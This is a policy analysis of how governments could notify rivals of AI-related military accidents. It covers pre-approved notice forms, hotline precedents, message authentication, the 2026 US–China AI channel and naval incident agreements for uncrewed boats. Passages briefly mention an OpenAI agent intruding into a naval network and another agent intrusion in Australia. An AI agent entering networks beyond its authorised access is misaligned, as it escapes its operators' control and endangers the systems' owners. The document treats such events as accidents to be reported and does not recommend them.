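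The protection may matter more than the penalty. The threat of a fine is weak when a company finds an intrusion nobody else has noticed, because the company can expect to get away with silence. OpenAI and Anthropic, another American AI company, told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. For now, the companies decide for themselves whether to report.

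### Ninety-four minutes against thirty

Suppose the rival's commander takes thirty minutes after the ramming to decide whether to send his two destroyers. The table shows how news from the swarm travels through the ordinary chain and through a shorter one, starting at 03:50, when the patrol boat has lost its steering. The shorter chain uses a notice that the head of government approved and translators prepared months earlier. All the durations are invented.

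| Step | Ordinary chain | Finished at | Pre-approved notice | Finished at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 4 min | 03:54 | 4 min | 03:54 |
| Unit report or check | 10 min | 04:04 | 6 min | 04:00 |
| Command check | 25 min | 04:29 | None | – |
| Political release | 40 min | 05:09 | Done in advance | – |
| Translation and sending | 15 min | 05:24 | 5 min | 04:05 |
| Total | 94 min | | 15 min | |

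If the alert goes through the ordinary chain, the rival's commander has heard nothing when he decides at 04:20. His destroyers take an hour to reach the boats, so they are there by 05:20, and the explanation arrives at 05:24.

Working faster will not fix this, because the message would still need 47 minutes if everyone in the ordinary chain took half as long. Removing the political release, the slowest step, leaves 54 minutes. The total falls below thirty minutes only if both the release and the command check are removed, and the remaining 29 minutes leave no room for a dropped call. Both decisions therefore have to be made before the accident.

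Even the four-minute estimate for detection is optimistic, because the operator's screen showed all twelve boats in their places. The boats would need a collision alarm that works without the satellite signal. Otherwise, the navy might first hear of the ramming from the rival.

The head of government would approve a short form before any crisis, with blanks for the time, place and kind of event. When an event occurs, a duty officer would fill in the form and send it. The form would state the event and what the owner has done to stop it, and would leave the cause open. The leader's office should get the same text at the same moment so that she can follow it with a call. Approving the form in advance would also let her political supporters and opponents debate such admissions before one is needed.

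Under Kahl's pledge on routine encounters, an operator's silence counts as a refusal to use a weapon. A notice needs the opposite rule, so that the duty officer sends it if the leader's office doesn't answer.

At 04:05 the notice has reached the rival's government but not its destroyers. The government has fifteen minutes left to get it to the commander, and if the relay takes twenty, he will decide before reading it. The Norwegian note and the email to Services Australia were also received but did not reach the people who needed them in time. Each side should therefore measure how long a message takes to travel from its receiving desk to its ships, and tell the other.

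### False and premature notices

A faster notice is more likely to be wrong, and a false notice may alarm a rival who had noticed nothing, embarrass the sender, and make the rival's duty officers slower to believe the next one.

Let q be the probability that an alert is genuine when the duty officer has to decide, b the harm that a prompt notice of a real incident would avert, and w the cost of a false notice. Sending is worthwhile if qb > (1 − q)w, which means that

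q > w / (b + w)

With invented values of b = 100 and w = 10, the officer should send an alert whenever it is more than about 9 per cent likely to be genuine. If the navy's collision alarms go off forty times a year and two are real, an officer who forwarded every alarm would be right 5 per cent of the time, which is below the threshold. If a six-minute check eliminates nine in ten of the false alarms and keeps both real ones, the officer would send about six alerts a year, and about a third would be genuine, which is well above the threshold. The six-minute check is therefore worthwhile, but a further 25 minutes at headquarters would add little to the officer's confidence and would use up the rival's whole decision window.

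In a tense week, w rises because a mistaken report of a ramming could put both fleets on alert, but b rises too. With b = 500 and w = 100, the threshold is about 17 per cent, and the same check still passes.

The right rule depends on the kind of event. A false report of a collision does little harm, since the rival can radio its patrol boat and learn that it is undamaged. A false report of a missile launch could be disastrous, but it is also unlikely, because a crew can see whether its launcher is empty. A pre-approved notice works for both. It works less well for intrusions by software agents, because an engineer may need days to confirm what an agent did and the victim may have no quick way to check. A government could give its technical staff a day to send a first notice of an intrusion, unless the agent may have entered a nuclear command network, where waiting is too dangerous.

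A government that rammed the patrol boat on purpose could send the same form, so the rival should treat the notice as a claim to check. The sender should expect it to do no more than delay the rival's order to sail. If a notice is false or mistaken, the sender should correct it in the same format and through the same desk, and the two governments should agree beforehand not to hold the notice against the officer who sent it.

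## Choosing the channel and writing its messages

For a pre-approved notice to get through at 04:05, the duty officer must know where to send it and someone at the other end must be awake to read it. Rival governments have been building communication lines for this purpose since 1963. The four in the table differ most in who answers them, which largely determines how useful each would be to the swarm's owner.

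| Channel | Who answers | Hours | What it carries | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington–Moscow link (1963) | Operators and translators, who pass messages to the head of government | Day and night | Written text, each side in its own language | Leaders' messages in crises, first in June 1967 |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (agreed 1987) | Duty officers in the US State Department and the Russian defence ministry | Day and night | Notices in fixed formats | Tens of thousands of arms control notices |
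| US–China defence telephone link (2008) | Defence ministers and senior defence officials | By appointment | Speech, through interpreters | Occasional calls |
| US–Russia cyber arrangement (2013) | Computer emergency teams, the two risk reduction centres, and one senior official each in the White House and the Kremlin | Day and night at the centres | Technical data, formal notices and questions, speech | A US warning in October 2016 |

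### What the older lines could do for the swarm

The Washington–Moscow link followed the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when some messages between the leaders took hours to arrive. It has always carried text rather than voice, which gives translators time to get the words right and leaves both governments with the same record. The memorandum of June 1963 obliged each side to keep its end working continuously and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government.

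An early use of the link addressed a problem like the swarm's. On 8 June 1967, during the war between Israel and its neighbours, Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty off the Sinai coast. President Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were flying towards the ship to investigate. Soviet radar crews could have taken those aircraft for the start of an American intervention, so the explanation had to reach Moscow quickly. But a line between heads of government is poorly suited to reporting a damaged patrol boat, because the message would need a leader's attention at both ends and its source would suggest that the matter is grave.

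The risk reduction centres work at a lower level. Their officers mostly exchange notices whose contents are set by treaty. A 1988 agreement, for example, requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice of the date, launch area and impact area of any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. Under the New START treaty on nuclear arms, the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notices in twelve years, or nearly six a day. An officer who handles that many will spot an odd one and know whom to call. The swarm's notice would suit these centres well, although most of the notices they handle concern planned events.

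China and the United States have no equivalent centre. Their defence ministries share a telephone link, and in 2015 they added an annex on using it to notify each other of a military crisis. Staff normally arrange a call before the principals speak, and Beijing has sometimes declined a call. After the ramming, the rival's commander would have decided what to do long before the ministers found a time to talk. The link would be more useful the next day, when a minister could answer questions that no form covered.

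The cyber arrangement is the closest precedent for AI. Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin announced it in June 2013, when both governments were worried about intrusions of unclear origin. It combined three kinds of contact. The two countries' computer emergency response teams would exchange technical information about malicious software that seemed to come from the other's territory. The risk reduction centres would carry urgent notices and questions about national security incidents. If an incident became a crisis, the White House cybersecurity coordinator could speak to a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council over a secure line.

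Responding to an AI accident requires the same division of labour, but the arrangement did not guarantee that all three groups would work from the same facts. A technical team could be describing a fault to its counterpart while an official on the secure line alleged an attack. Using the same reference number for an incident on every line would at least let the recipients notice the contradiction.

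The 2013 cyber arrangement offers a sensible layout for an incident channel, but almost no evidence about whether a rival would believe an admission sent over it. The Obama administration used it on 31 October 2016, about a week before the US presidential election, to warn Moscow through the risk reduction centre against interfering in the vote. American officials described the reply as noncommittal. The warning was an accusation, and neither government is publicly known to have used the arrangement to report an accident of its own.

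### The channel agreed in September 2026

Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reported the next day that the talks had left out export controls on chips and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal. But Bessent was already telling CNBC that the two sides had agreed, according to ifeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026).

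The presidents confirmed the idea in Washington later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly translations of each other. Each establishes a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text refers to SI incidents, with the next exchange expected "by November 2026", while the Chinese text refers to AI incidents, with the exchange expected "in November 2026". The White House said the leaders had chosen the term "super intelligence", but Beijing's text did not use it. A duty officer could avoid the dispute over terms by describing the system involved, for example as "uncrewed boats steered by software".

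On 10 November Bessent described the channel in more detail. Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026) relays the official text, under which each country could promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own superintelligence models. That wording leaves gaps. If criminals in a third country use a freely downloadable Chinese model to attack an American hospital, it isn't clear that Beijing would have to report the attack or would even know about it. The victim may also notice an intrusion before the model's owner does. The channel should therefore accept questions as well as incident reports, as the 2013 arrangement did.

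EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week after the speech, the public texts still did not specify who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that without shared criteria and a common idea of how to respond, one side could still mistake a technical event for an attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, asked whether an incident meant a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and "who sits at each end".

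Some people on the Chinese side seem to want firmer rules than Bessent described. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reprints a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, which had spoken to someone involved in the negotiations. The commentary says the two sides need to settle which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share, and what happens when a government fails to report. It says that without reports, nobody can build a record of cases and learn how the risks develop. The penalty for failing to report is the hardest item, because neither government can fine the other. The likeliest sanction is that the other side stops reporting too, which would hurt both.

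#### Whether the dialogue has met

China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue during that month's trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, led it. The date of the second round comes from a single report. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet UDN, reports that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next exchange as due that month. Whether it took place is unconfirmed. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but that was a summit, not a round of the dialogue.

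#### Advanced AI and military AI

The dialogue and channel grew out of trade talks and deal mainly with advanced models in general. Bessent expected the two sides to compare how they test these models before release. The armed forces have a separate track. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two sides also promised at the September summit to speed up work on military crisis communications, and the two militaries are still negotiating a memorandum on that. The understanding that humans should take part in military decisions is also separate, and Bessent did not connect it to the channel.

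The case of the twelve boats could fall partly outside both channels. Their classifier is modest software, not a superintelligence model, so the AI channel may not cover it. A military line would cover the collision, but its officers might not know what to ask about a classifier. An OpenAI agent in a Chinese naval network creates the opposite problem, because a company is responsible for the accident but the alarm goes off in a military headquarters.

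The simplest rule would sort incidents by what the other side sees. If a military platform hits something or crosses a line, the notice goes to the military desk. If software enters a network, the notice goes to the AI channel. If that network is military, the notice goes to both, with the same reference number. An officer can apply this rule without knowing what kind of model was involved, and at worst two desks receive the same message.

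### Setting the notification threshold

Among the experts who suggested triggers to VOA, Triolo proposed a low threshold (unauthorised access by an agent) and Chan proposed a high one (grave damage). Sisson sorts incidents by origin, separating accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

For Sisson's category of deliberate attacks, the reporting threshold should cover attacks that a government discovers but did not order. A government won't report its own attack, but it might report one by criminals using its companies' models, and it would have a strong interest in doing so before the victim blamed the state. The agreement should also specify that reporting an attack does not mean accepting responsibility for it.

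#### What a low or a high threshold costs

Suppose, using invented numbers, that in a typical year a navy's uncrewed boats leave their areas 400 times with nobody near, come close to a foreign vessel 30 times, and hit one twice. If the navy sends a prompt notice and the rival acts on it in time, the notice averts harm worth 0.1 for a harmless stray, 5 for a close approach and 100 for a collision. Each notice also harms the navy by 2, through embarrassment and lost secrets. The rival's desk handles a moderate flow of notices best. It misses many if they arrive daily and is out of practice if they arrive twice a year.

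| What the navy reports | Notices a year | Share acted on in time | Harm averted | Cost of notices | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every stray, approach and collision | 432 | 60% | 234 | 864 | −630 |
| Close approaches and collisions | 32 | 95% | 332.5 | 64 | 268.5 |
| Collisions only | 2 | 80% | 160 | 4 | 156 |

The lowest threshold does worst, partly because staff at the rival's desk start to miss reports of collisions among the reports of strays. It would also give the rival a fairly good map of where the boats patrol. The highest threshold produces the fewest messages but leaves 30 close approaches a year unexplained, and the rival may conclude that the navy is rehearsing something.

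Reporting collisions alone has a higher net benefit than the middle threshold if each notice places a burden of more than 5.75 on the sender, and a secretive navy may well think that it does. Negotiators could reduce this burden by using two grades of notice. Collisions, shots and border crossings would need an urgent notice within minutes. Close approaches would go into a short bulletin within a day, with the location rounded to the nearest ten miles. At 30 bulletins a year, the officers at both ends would handle one about every twelve days, which should be often enough to remember how the form works.

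#### Wording it for incidents without a known cause

A 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow on reducing the risk of nuclear war solved part of the drafting problem. It requires immediate notice of an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that could involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. The word "unexplained" means a government doesn't have to finish investigating before it reports. The agreement also requires notice of signs of interference with missile warning systems if this could create such a risk. That clause would be a good starting point for incidents in which an AI agent is found in a warning network.

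For the swarm, negotiators could write: "Send an urgent notice when a system of yours, without orders, has struck, fired on or entered something of ours, or has done something that we could take for an attack." The last clause would catch cases nobody thought of, but it depends on the sender's judgement, so negotiators should rely mainly on the list of concrete events. A government that is unsure should send the notice and say so.

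#### Whom to reach

The experts' suggestions are compatible if each applies to incidents of a different severity. Triolo's dedicated technical staff could take a day to handle unauthorised access that has done no damage. Incidents that cause the kind of damage Chan describes should go to the duty desks at once, with technical staff joining afterwards. If an incident affects nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure, as in Sisson's case, both leaders should be told in the first minutes while the duty desks send the form.

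Technical staff will want to say more than their governments allow. Chan, quoted by EconoTimes, suggested that cooperation might begin with limited, non-sensitive technical information. Triolo told VOA that an incident channel could stay useful when tension is high, but that how long it lasted would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information. Agreeing on the form's contents beforehand reduces the risk that staff will disclose such information.

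### The first notice and the follow-up

The table shows two invented messages about the swarm. The duty officer sends the first on the pre-approved form. The head of government approves the second herself, because it contains facts that nobody could clear in advance.

| Field | First notice, 04:05 | Follow-up, 05:05 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About 03:45 on 14 May, local time (19:45 on 13 May, UTC) | Two collisions, at 03:44 and 03:46 by our boats' clocks, which we have not yet checked |
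| Place | The position in your patrol boat's distress call. Do not rely on positions that our boats transmit | Unchanged |
| System | Twelve uncrewed patrol boats, steered by software. They carry no weapons | Unchanged. Two of the twelve struck your vessel |
| State of control | We ordered all twelve to halt at 03:57. Ten have confirmed. Two have not answered | All twelve have stopped. We have recalled our other uncrewed boats to harbour |
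| Intent | Fleet headquarters ordered no action against your vessel. We do not yet know the cause | The control ship's log contains no order to ram. We are still checking other routes. The boats had wrong position data, and we do not know why |
| Request | Keep other vessels two nautical miles from the boats, except to rescue your crew. Tell us if you need help. Our warships will hold their positions, and we ask yours to do the same | Tell us whether your ships' satellite positions drifted between 03:10 and 03:50 |
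| Next update | 05:05, even if we have nothing new | 07:00 |

The first notice's line on intent is limited to what the navy can confirm with one call to fleet headquarters. "No human ordered this" would be more reassuring, but the navy cannot know that twenty minutes after the collision. If an investigator later found that a captain had changed the patrol area, the navy would have to revise its statement, as India did after its missile crash, and the rival would doubt the rest of the notice.

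The location in the notice needs unusual care because the boats' own position readings are unreliable. If the form filled in those readings automatically, the notice would put all twelve boats inside the patrol area and contradict what the rival's sailors could see. The patrol boat's distress call is a better source, since the rival already accepts it. Giving the time in both UTC and local time prevents confusion over the date, which is easy to get wrong when an accident happens before dawn.

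Admitting that two boats have not answered is embarrassing, but it protects the rival's rescuers. It also makes the notice more believable, since a navy covering up an attack would have little reason to reveal that it had lost control of two boats.

The request to hold warships back could look like a trick to gain time, so the sender offers to hold back its own as well. Asking whether the rival's satellite receivers also drifted is riskier. If they did, both navies learn that the fault lay outside the boats. But the question also reveals the boats' weakness, and a rival that did the jamming is unlikely to answer truthfully. A navy should decide in peacetime whether it would ever ask.

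The sender chose 05:05 for the next update because, if the rival's destroyers had sailed at 04:20, the message could still reach them on the way. A missed update would alarm the rival more than an update without news, so it is better to promise a later time that the sender can meet than an earlier one it might miss.

The rival's desk also needs a reply form, since neither government has said what should follow an alert. Three lines would be enough to record when the notice arrived, when it reached the forces at sea, and what those forces will do next. If the second line is blank at 04:15, the sender knows that the destroyers may still be unaware of the alert and can try the minister's telephone or a radio call between ships. The agreement on the forms should state that a notice is not an admission of legal fault, or lawyers will want to review each one before it is sent.

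Both sides should print the forms in both languages with numbered fields. Then, even before a translator arrives, an officer who doesn't read the sender's language can see that field 4 concerns control and that "10 of 12" means two boats are not under control.

### Forged voices and texts

A forged message can do more harm on a trusted channel than on an ordinary telephone. In November 2008, during the terrorist attacks in Mumbai, a man posing as India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, got through to Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened war. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that staff had skipped the usual checks because of the tension, and that Pakistan put its air force on high alert. That caller had to rely on his own acting, but software can now copy a minister's voice from recordings of his speeches.

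A forger's most useful message about an AI accident might be a reassuring one. A third party that wanted a war could attack a ship and send the standard accident notice in the AI owner's name, so that the rival held back while the attack continued. It could also forge an ultimatum, or flood the desk with false alarms until the officers stopped reading them.

To keep messages secret, the 1963 memorandum had each government prepare the coding tapes for its own messages and deliver them through its embassy in the other capital. Neither side had to reveal its own cipher machines. But encryption alone does not prove that a message arrived unaltered. With tapes of this kind, an interceptor who knows that a message says "10" at a certain point can change that number without learning the code.

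A modern channel would therefore add an authentication tag, a short code that depends on the whole message. The two desks share a secret key *k*, which couriers deliver by hand. For message number *n* with text *m*, the sender computes

t = MAC(k, n, m)

where MAC is a published function for producing such tags. The receiver does the same calculation and compares the results. Changing a single digit of the text gives a different tag, and someone without the key would have to guess it. With a tag of 128 bits, the chance of guessing right in one try is one in 2¹²⁸. The number *n* matters because an attacker could record the genuine notice "all twelve have stopped" and send it again after a different accident a month later. The receiver would see that it had already processed that number, and reject the copy.

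Because both desks hold the shared key *k*, either could have produced any tag, so a government that leaks a notice cannot use the tag to prove that its rival wrote it. A digital signature, which only the sender can create, would provide that proof. It would also stop a government that regretted an admission from claiming the message was forged. The shared key is probably better for the first notice, because a government will admit an accident more readily if its rival cannot prove the admission to other states. Signatures would suit the evidence that follows, such as log extracts, because the sender wants others to believe it.

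Voice calls need simpler precautions. An officer who receives an unexpected call should hang up and call back on a number that the two sides exchanged in person. The caller should give the reference number of the written notice, and nobody should move forces because of a call until that notice has arrived. Ministers dislike being called back, so both governments should agree on the call-back rule beforehand and apply it to everyone.

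A genuine notice will sometimes fail the check, perhaps because an officer loaded last month's key. If the receiving officer discards it, the destroyers sail. He should forward it immediately, marked "not verified", and call the sender back while the commander reads it. The call takes perhaps three of the fifteen remaining minutes, which leaves the commander time to change his mind.

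## Placing the link in a military agreement with regular reviews

An institution has to run the channel between the two duty desks by printing the forms, changing the keys, and asking afterwards why a notice took twenty minutes to reach the ships. The simplest host is an agreement between the armed forces that sets rules of conduct and provides for regular meetings to review what went wrong. The best-known example dates from 1972 and dealt with a problem much like the swarm's. Ships of two hostile navies sometimes collided, and neither side could be sure what the other had intended.

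### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet captains shadowed each other's warships closely, cut across their bows and aimed guns at them. On two consecutive days in May 1967, Soviet ships scraped the American destroyer Walker in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past the carrier Essex. Washington proposed talks in 1968 and Moscow accepted in 1970. The American navy secretary, John Warner, and the head of the Soviet navy, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972.

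The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet or where it could sail. Its rules dealt with conduct:

- Ships keep well clear of each other, and a ship that shadows another stays far enough away not to endanger or hamper it.
- Crews do not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, launch objects towards it, or shine searchlights on its bridge.
- Pilots do not simulate attacks, perform aerobatics over ships, or drop objects dangerously close to them.
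- Ships in sight of each other signal what they are about to do.
- Each navy announces dangerous activities by radio, as a rule three to five days ahead.

Most of the signals came from the International Code of Signals, a set of flag and light messages that mariners of all countries use. The two navies added a short list for naval operations, such as preparing to launch aircraft. An American captain could therefore learn what a Soviet ship was about to do without speaking Russian or trusting its captain.

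The Soviet side wanted fixed minimum distances and the American side did not. The agreement left the question to a committee, which never produced figures. An experienced captain can work with "well clear", but a programmer needs a number, so an agreement on uncrewed boats would have to set specific distances.

After a collision, the two navies exchanged information through the naval attachés in Washington and Moscow. Delegations of naval officers met once a year to review the past year's complaints. The agreement renewed automatically every three years unless one side gave six months' notice.

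### How much of the fall the agreement explains

By the usual estimate, serious incidents fell from more than a hundred a year in the late 1960s to around forty a year by the early 1980s. The public counts are rough, and the two navies did not always agree on which incidents were serious. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report by Thomas Shugart for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concludes that the agreement made collisions and near-collisions fewer and less severe but did not end them.

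A fall from 100 incidents a year to 40 is a 60 per cent reduction, but the agreement's effect may have been smaller. Governments tend to negotiate after a bad spell, and if a normal year would have brought 70 incidents anyway, the agreement accounts for at most the fall from 70 to 40, or 43 per cent. The effect may also have been larger. The Soviet navy spent far more time in distant waters in the 1970s than in the 1960s, and if encounters between the two fleets doubled, incidents per encounter fell by 80 per cent.

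Relations between Washington and Moscow also improved in the early 1970s, and that alone could have made captains behave better. Two episodes suggest that it was not the whole explanation for the drop in incidents. During the Middle East war of October 1973, some 150 American and Soviet vessels crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without a serious collision. When relations worsened again after 1979, incidents did not return to their old level, though some were serious. In 1984 a Soviet submarine hit the carrier Kitty Hawk, and the Soviet carrier Minsk fired flares at an American frigate. British figures would provide a better test, because Britain had no such agreement with the Soviet Union until 1986. If British incidents fell as fast as American ones in the 1970s, improved relations deserve most of the credit. Without that comparison, it is reasonable to believe that the agreement helped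 a good deal, but nobody can say exactly how much.

The agreement's survival is easier to explain. Neither navy had to give up a ship or open a base to inspectors, so the agreement faced little domestic opposition. Naval officers conducted the reviews with little press coverage, and a delegation could accept a complaint without admitting fault in public. Each navy could also see a breach when it happened and respond in kind. In 1985, after a Soviet sentry shot and killed an American officer in East Germany, a dispute over the social events around the annual meeting delayed it, but the navies later resumed their meetings.

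### The American and Chinese versions

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the American and Chinese defence ministers signed in January 1998, set up regular meetings but no rules for encounters between the two militaries. According to UDN, it provides for a yearly meeting led by generals or admirals, with working groups below it. When a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft collided near Hainan in April 2001, killing the Chinese pilot, the two militaries had a forum to discuss the accident but had never agreed how close their aircraft could fly to each other. They added rules for encounters between ships in 2014 and between aircraft in 2015.

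| | 1972 agreement | 1998 agreement | 2014 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of conduct | Its own, plus the ordinary rules for shipping | None | Drawn largely from existing rules for shipping and aircraft |
| Review | Yearly, between navies | Yearly, plus working groups | At the meetings under the 1998 agreement |
| Uncrewed systems | Aircraft must be "manned" and warships must have a crew | No rules to apply | Shugart thinks they need amending |
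| When relations turned bad | One delayed meeting in 1985 | China suspended meetings from 2022 to 2024 | Close approaches continued |

The suspension followed the August 2022 visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. Meetings resumed in April 2024 and have taken place twice a year since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. Higher-level contacts are no steadier. *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) reported that the minister declined to meet his American counterpart in November 2024, a year after the two sides had resumed such talks.

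Shugart thinks that Beijing treats military contact as a reward for less hostile American behaviour, whereas the American and Soviet navies valued it most when relations were poor. If he is right, copying the text of the 1972 agreement will not make a new one as durable.

The United States and the Soviet Union both sent fleets around the world and agreed that most of their encounters took place on the high seas, the only area their 1972 agreement covered. But in 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ships in Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed. Most American and Chinese encounters resemble that case, because they happen near China's coast, where the two governments disagree about who has the right to be. Negotiations could easily stall if the agreement had to begin by defining the area it covers. The negotiators would do better to write rules for encounters wherever they occur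 and state that the rules do not affect anyone's territorial claims.

### The Black Sea collision of March 2023

On 14 March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel and flew in front of an American MQ-9 Reaper, a large uncrewed surveillance aircraft, over the Black Sea, then struck it. The Reaper crashed in international waters. Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, argues that the fighter's actions would have violated the 1972 agreement, which Russia had inherited, if the Reaper had carried a crew. The agreement defines aircraft as "manned", which supports his argument.

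The same gap would affect the twelve boats. The 1972 agreement defines a warship as having a commissioned commander and a crew under naval discipline, so a boat without a crew probably falls outside that definition. If so, a rival could harass the boats, or the boats could ram a patrol vessel, without breaking the rules.

Russia denied that its aircraft had touched the drone. Two days later the Pentagon released footage from the drone's camera that shows a fighter closing in while spraying fuel and, afterwards, a bent propeller blade. Uncrewed aircraft can evidently record good evidence of an incident, but the Pentagon used this evidence in a public argument, where Moscow had strong reason to keep denying contact.

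In his CNAS report, Shugart accepts that confidence-building measures probably would not have prevented the collision, because a state that wants to break a rule can do so. Extending the definition to uncrewed aircraft would have had the more modest effect of stopping Russia from arguing that no rule applied and allowing officers to discuss the footage privately at a review meeting.

### Rules for machines that meet at sea

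Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), and Lauren Kahn later took up the idea. It would extend the approach of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement to autonomous ships and aircraft. States would agree on how these systems should behave when they meet, tell each other about possible deployments in disputed areas, and consult through military channels, perhaps with a hotline for incidents in progress. Horowitz and Scharre also consider marking systems with paint, lights or radio signals to show how autonomous they are, and keeping them out of some areas.

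Their best argument is that a rival cannot verify a boat's software but can watch what the boat does. The rival can therefore check compliance with a rule such as "stay 200 metres away" even if the code remains secret, and the rule applies equally to a boat that a person steers by remote control.

In Shugart's report, the test for each proposed rule is whether a rival can check that it is being followed. A rival can usually check a drone's position and speed, its lights and markings, its broadcasts, its routine behavior, and sometimes its weapons, but cannot readily check whether it is autonomous, how it will react to an attack, who operates it, or how many others are nearby. Marks that show a system's degree of autonomy are therefore a poor choice, because the rival cannot tell whether they are true. Horowitz and Scharre themselves worry that observers might trust such a mark and misunderstand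 it. A mark showing which radio frequency to call would be more useful.

The two proposals also differ on defensive fire. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that a state might declare that its autonomous vessels will shoot back if fired on but will never shoot first. They argue that the result could be stable if every state did the same. But the machine itself decides whether it is under fire. Suppose one side's boat mistakes a signal flare for a gunshot and shoots back. The other side's boat, now really under fire, does the same, and both sides have kept their promise. Shugart lists rules of engagement of this kind among the things a rival cannot verify in advance. Kahl's rule that a person must authorise each use of a weapon in routine encounters, except in defence against missiles, is safer.

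Shugart proposes three steps for the United States. It would first declare its own rules for uncrewed systems, together with allies and partners such as Japan, Australia and the Philippines. It would then negotiate minimal changes to the existing rules through the maritime consultations with China, and only afterwards attempt a fuller agreement. He would build on existing texts because both sides have already accepted them. He adds that China tends to regard trust as a condition for verification and suspects that inspections favour the stronger party, so American negotiators should probably avoid the word "verification" and rely on what ships already see of each other.

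### Drafting an annex on uncrewed systems

An annex to the 2014 rules could be short. The table draws on both proposals, and the distance is invented.

| Clause | How a rival could check it |
|---|---|
| The rules for encounters apply to uncrewed vessels and aircraft, and to crewed ones that approach them | By watching |
| An uncrewed vessel stays at least 200 metres from a foreign vessel unless a named officer approves a closer approach | Distance by radar; approval only from the log |
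| A vessel that has lost its radio link or its position stops and shows an agreed signal | By watching |
| A human answers on a published frequency for every group of uncrewed vessels | By calling |
| Neither side blinds the other's navigation sensors or jams its control links in routine encounters | Partly, by comparing receivers on several ships |
| After a collision or close approach, the owner keeps the log and brings agreed extracts to the next review | By matching them to codes deposited earlier |

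The signal for lost control, which is one of Shugart's recommendations, could be two red lights, one above the other. Sailors already know this signal, which under the ordinary shipping rules means that a vessel cannot manoeuvre as required. But a boat can show it only if it detects that something is wrong. The twelve boats did not, so the clause would achieve little without the second position source.

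Small vessels may also be unable to comply. Horowitz and Scharre recall that the old rules of naval warfare required ships to stop merchant vessels and ensure the safety of their crews. First World War submarines could not do this without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, and the rules soon collapsed. If a cheap uncrewed boat has no mast for lights and no power for a radio, navies will ignore a clause that demands both. A better clause would require the lights and radio on one boat in each group and require the others to stay near it.

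Shugart would let either side exempt its uncrewed systems from most of the measures at any time, for as long as it thinks necessary. Admirals will probably insist on something like this, but it means that either side could suspend the rules when they matter most. The annex could reduce this risk by making an exemption valid only after the other side has received notice of it. A navy that planned to ram something would then have to either break the rules or announce that it no longer follows them. The duties to report accidents and keep logs should have no exemptions.

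### The technical data that goes to the review

At the 1998 agreement's working-level meeting in Hawaii in November 2025, the two sides discussed typical encounters between their ships and aircraft, Reuters reported. Officers can judge a close pass from a film and a chart, but a classifier's mistake is harder to judge, so each delegation would need at least one engineer. The engineer would answer written questions from the other side and avoid wider discussion of sensors.

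For the ramming, the navy might send the following a month before the meeting:

- the reference number of the incident, with the first notice and every later correction;
- the sealed records for the hour before and the hour after, with the codes that prove them unchanged;
- the type of failure, with "unknown" as a permitted answer;
- the version of the software that was running, whether any boat still uses it, and what the engineers have changed;
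- the number of encounters with the rival's vessels over the year, and how many ended in a close approach.

The rival would bring its own radar tracks and count of encounters. The count reveals little, since both sides were present at every encounter. The classifier, the unedited sensor data and the rest of the patrol records would not be shared.

The meeting can judge whether a repair worked by counting encounters, though not quickly. Suppose the boats had six close approaches in 300 encounters before the repair and two in 200 after it, so the rate halved from 2 to 1 per cent. If the repair had no effect and the underlying rate was still 2 per cent, there would be about a 24 per cent chance of seeing two or fewer close approaches in 200 encounters. If the next 200 encounters also brought two, the chance of seeing four or fewer in all 400 would be about 10 per cent. The delegations should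 therefore keep a repair on the agenda for several meetings, even if the first report is good.

Yearly meetings are also too far apart for software. If the contractor updates the classifier every two months, the version that caused the ramming may be five updates out of date by the time anyone discusses it. The American and Chinese militaries already meet twice a year under the 1998 agreement, which helps, and the annex could add a session within thirty days of any collision.

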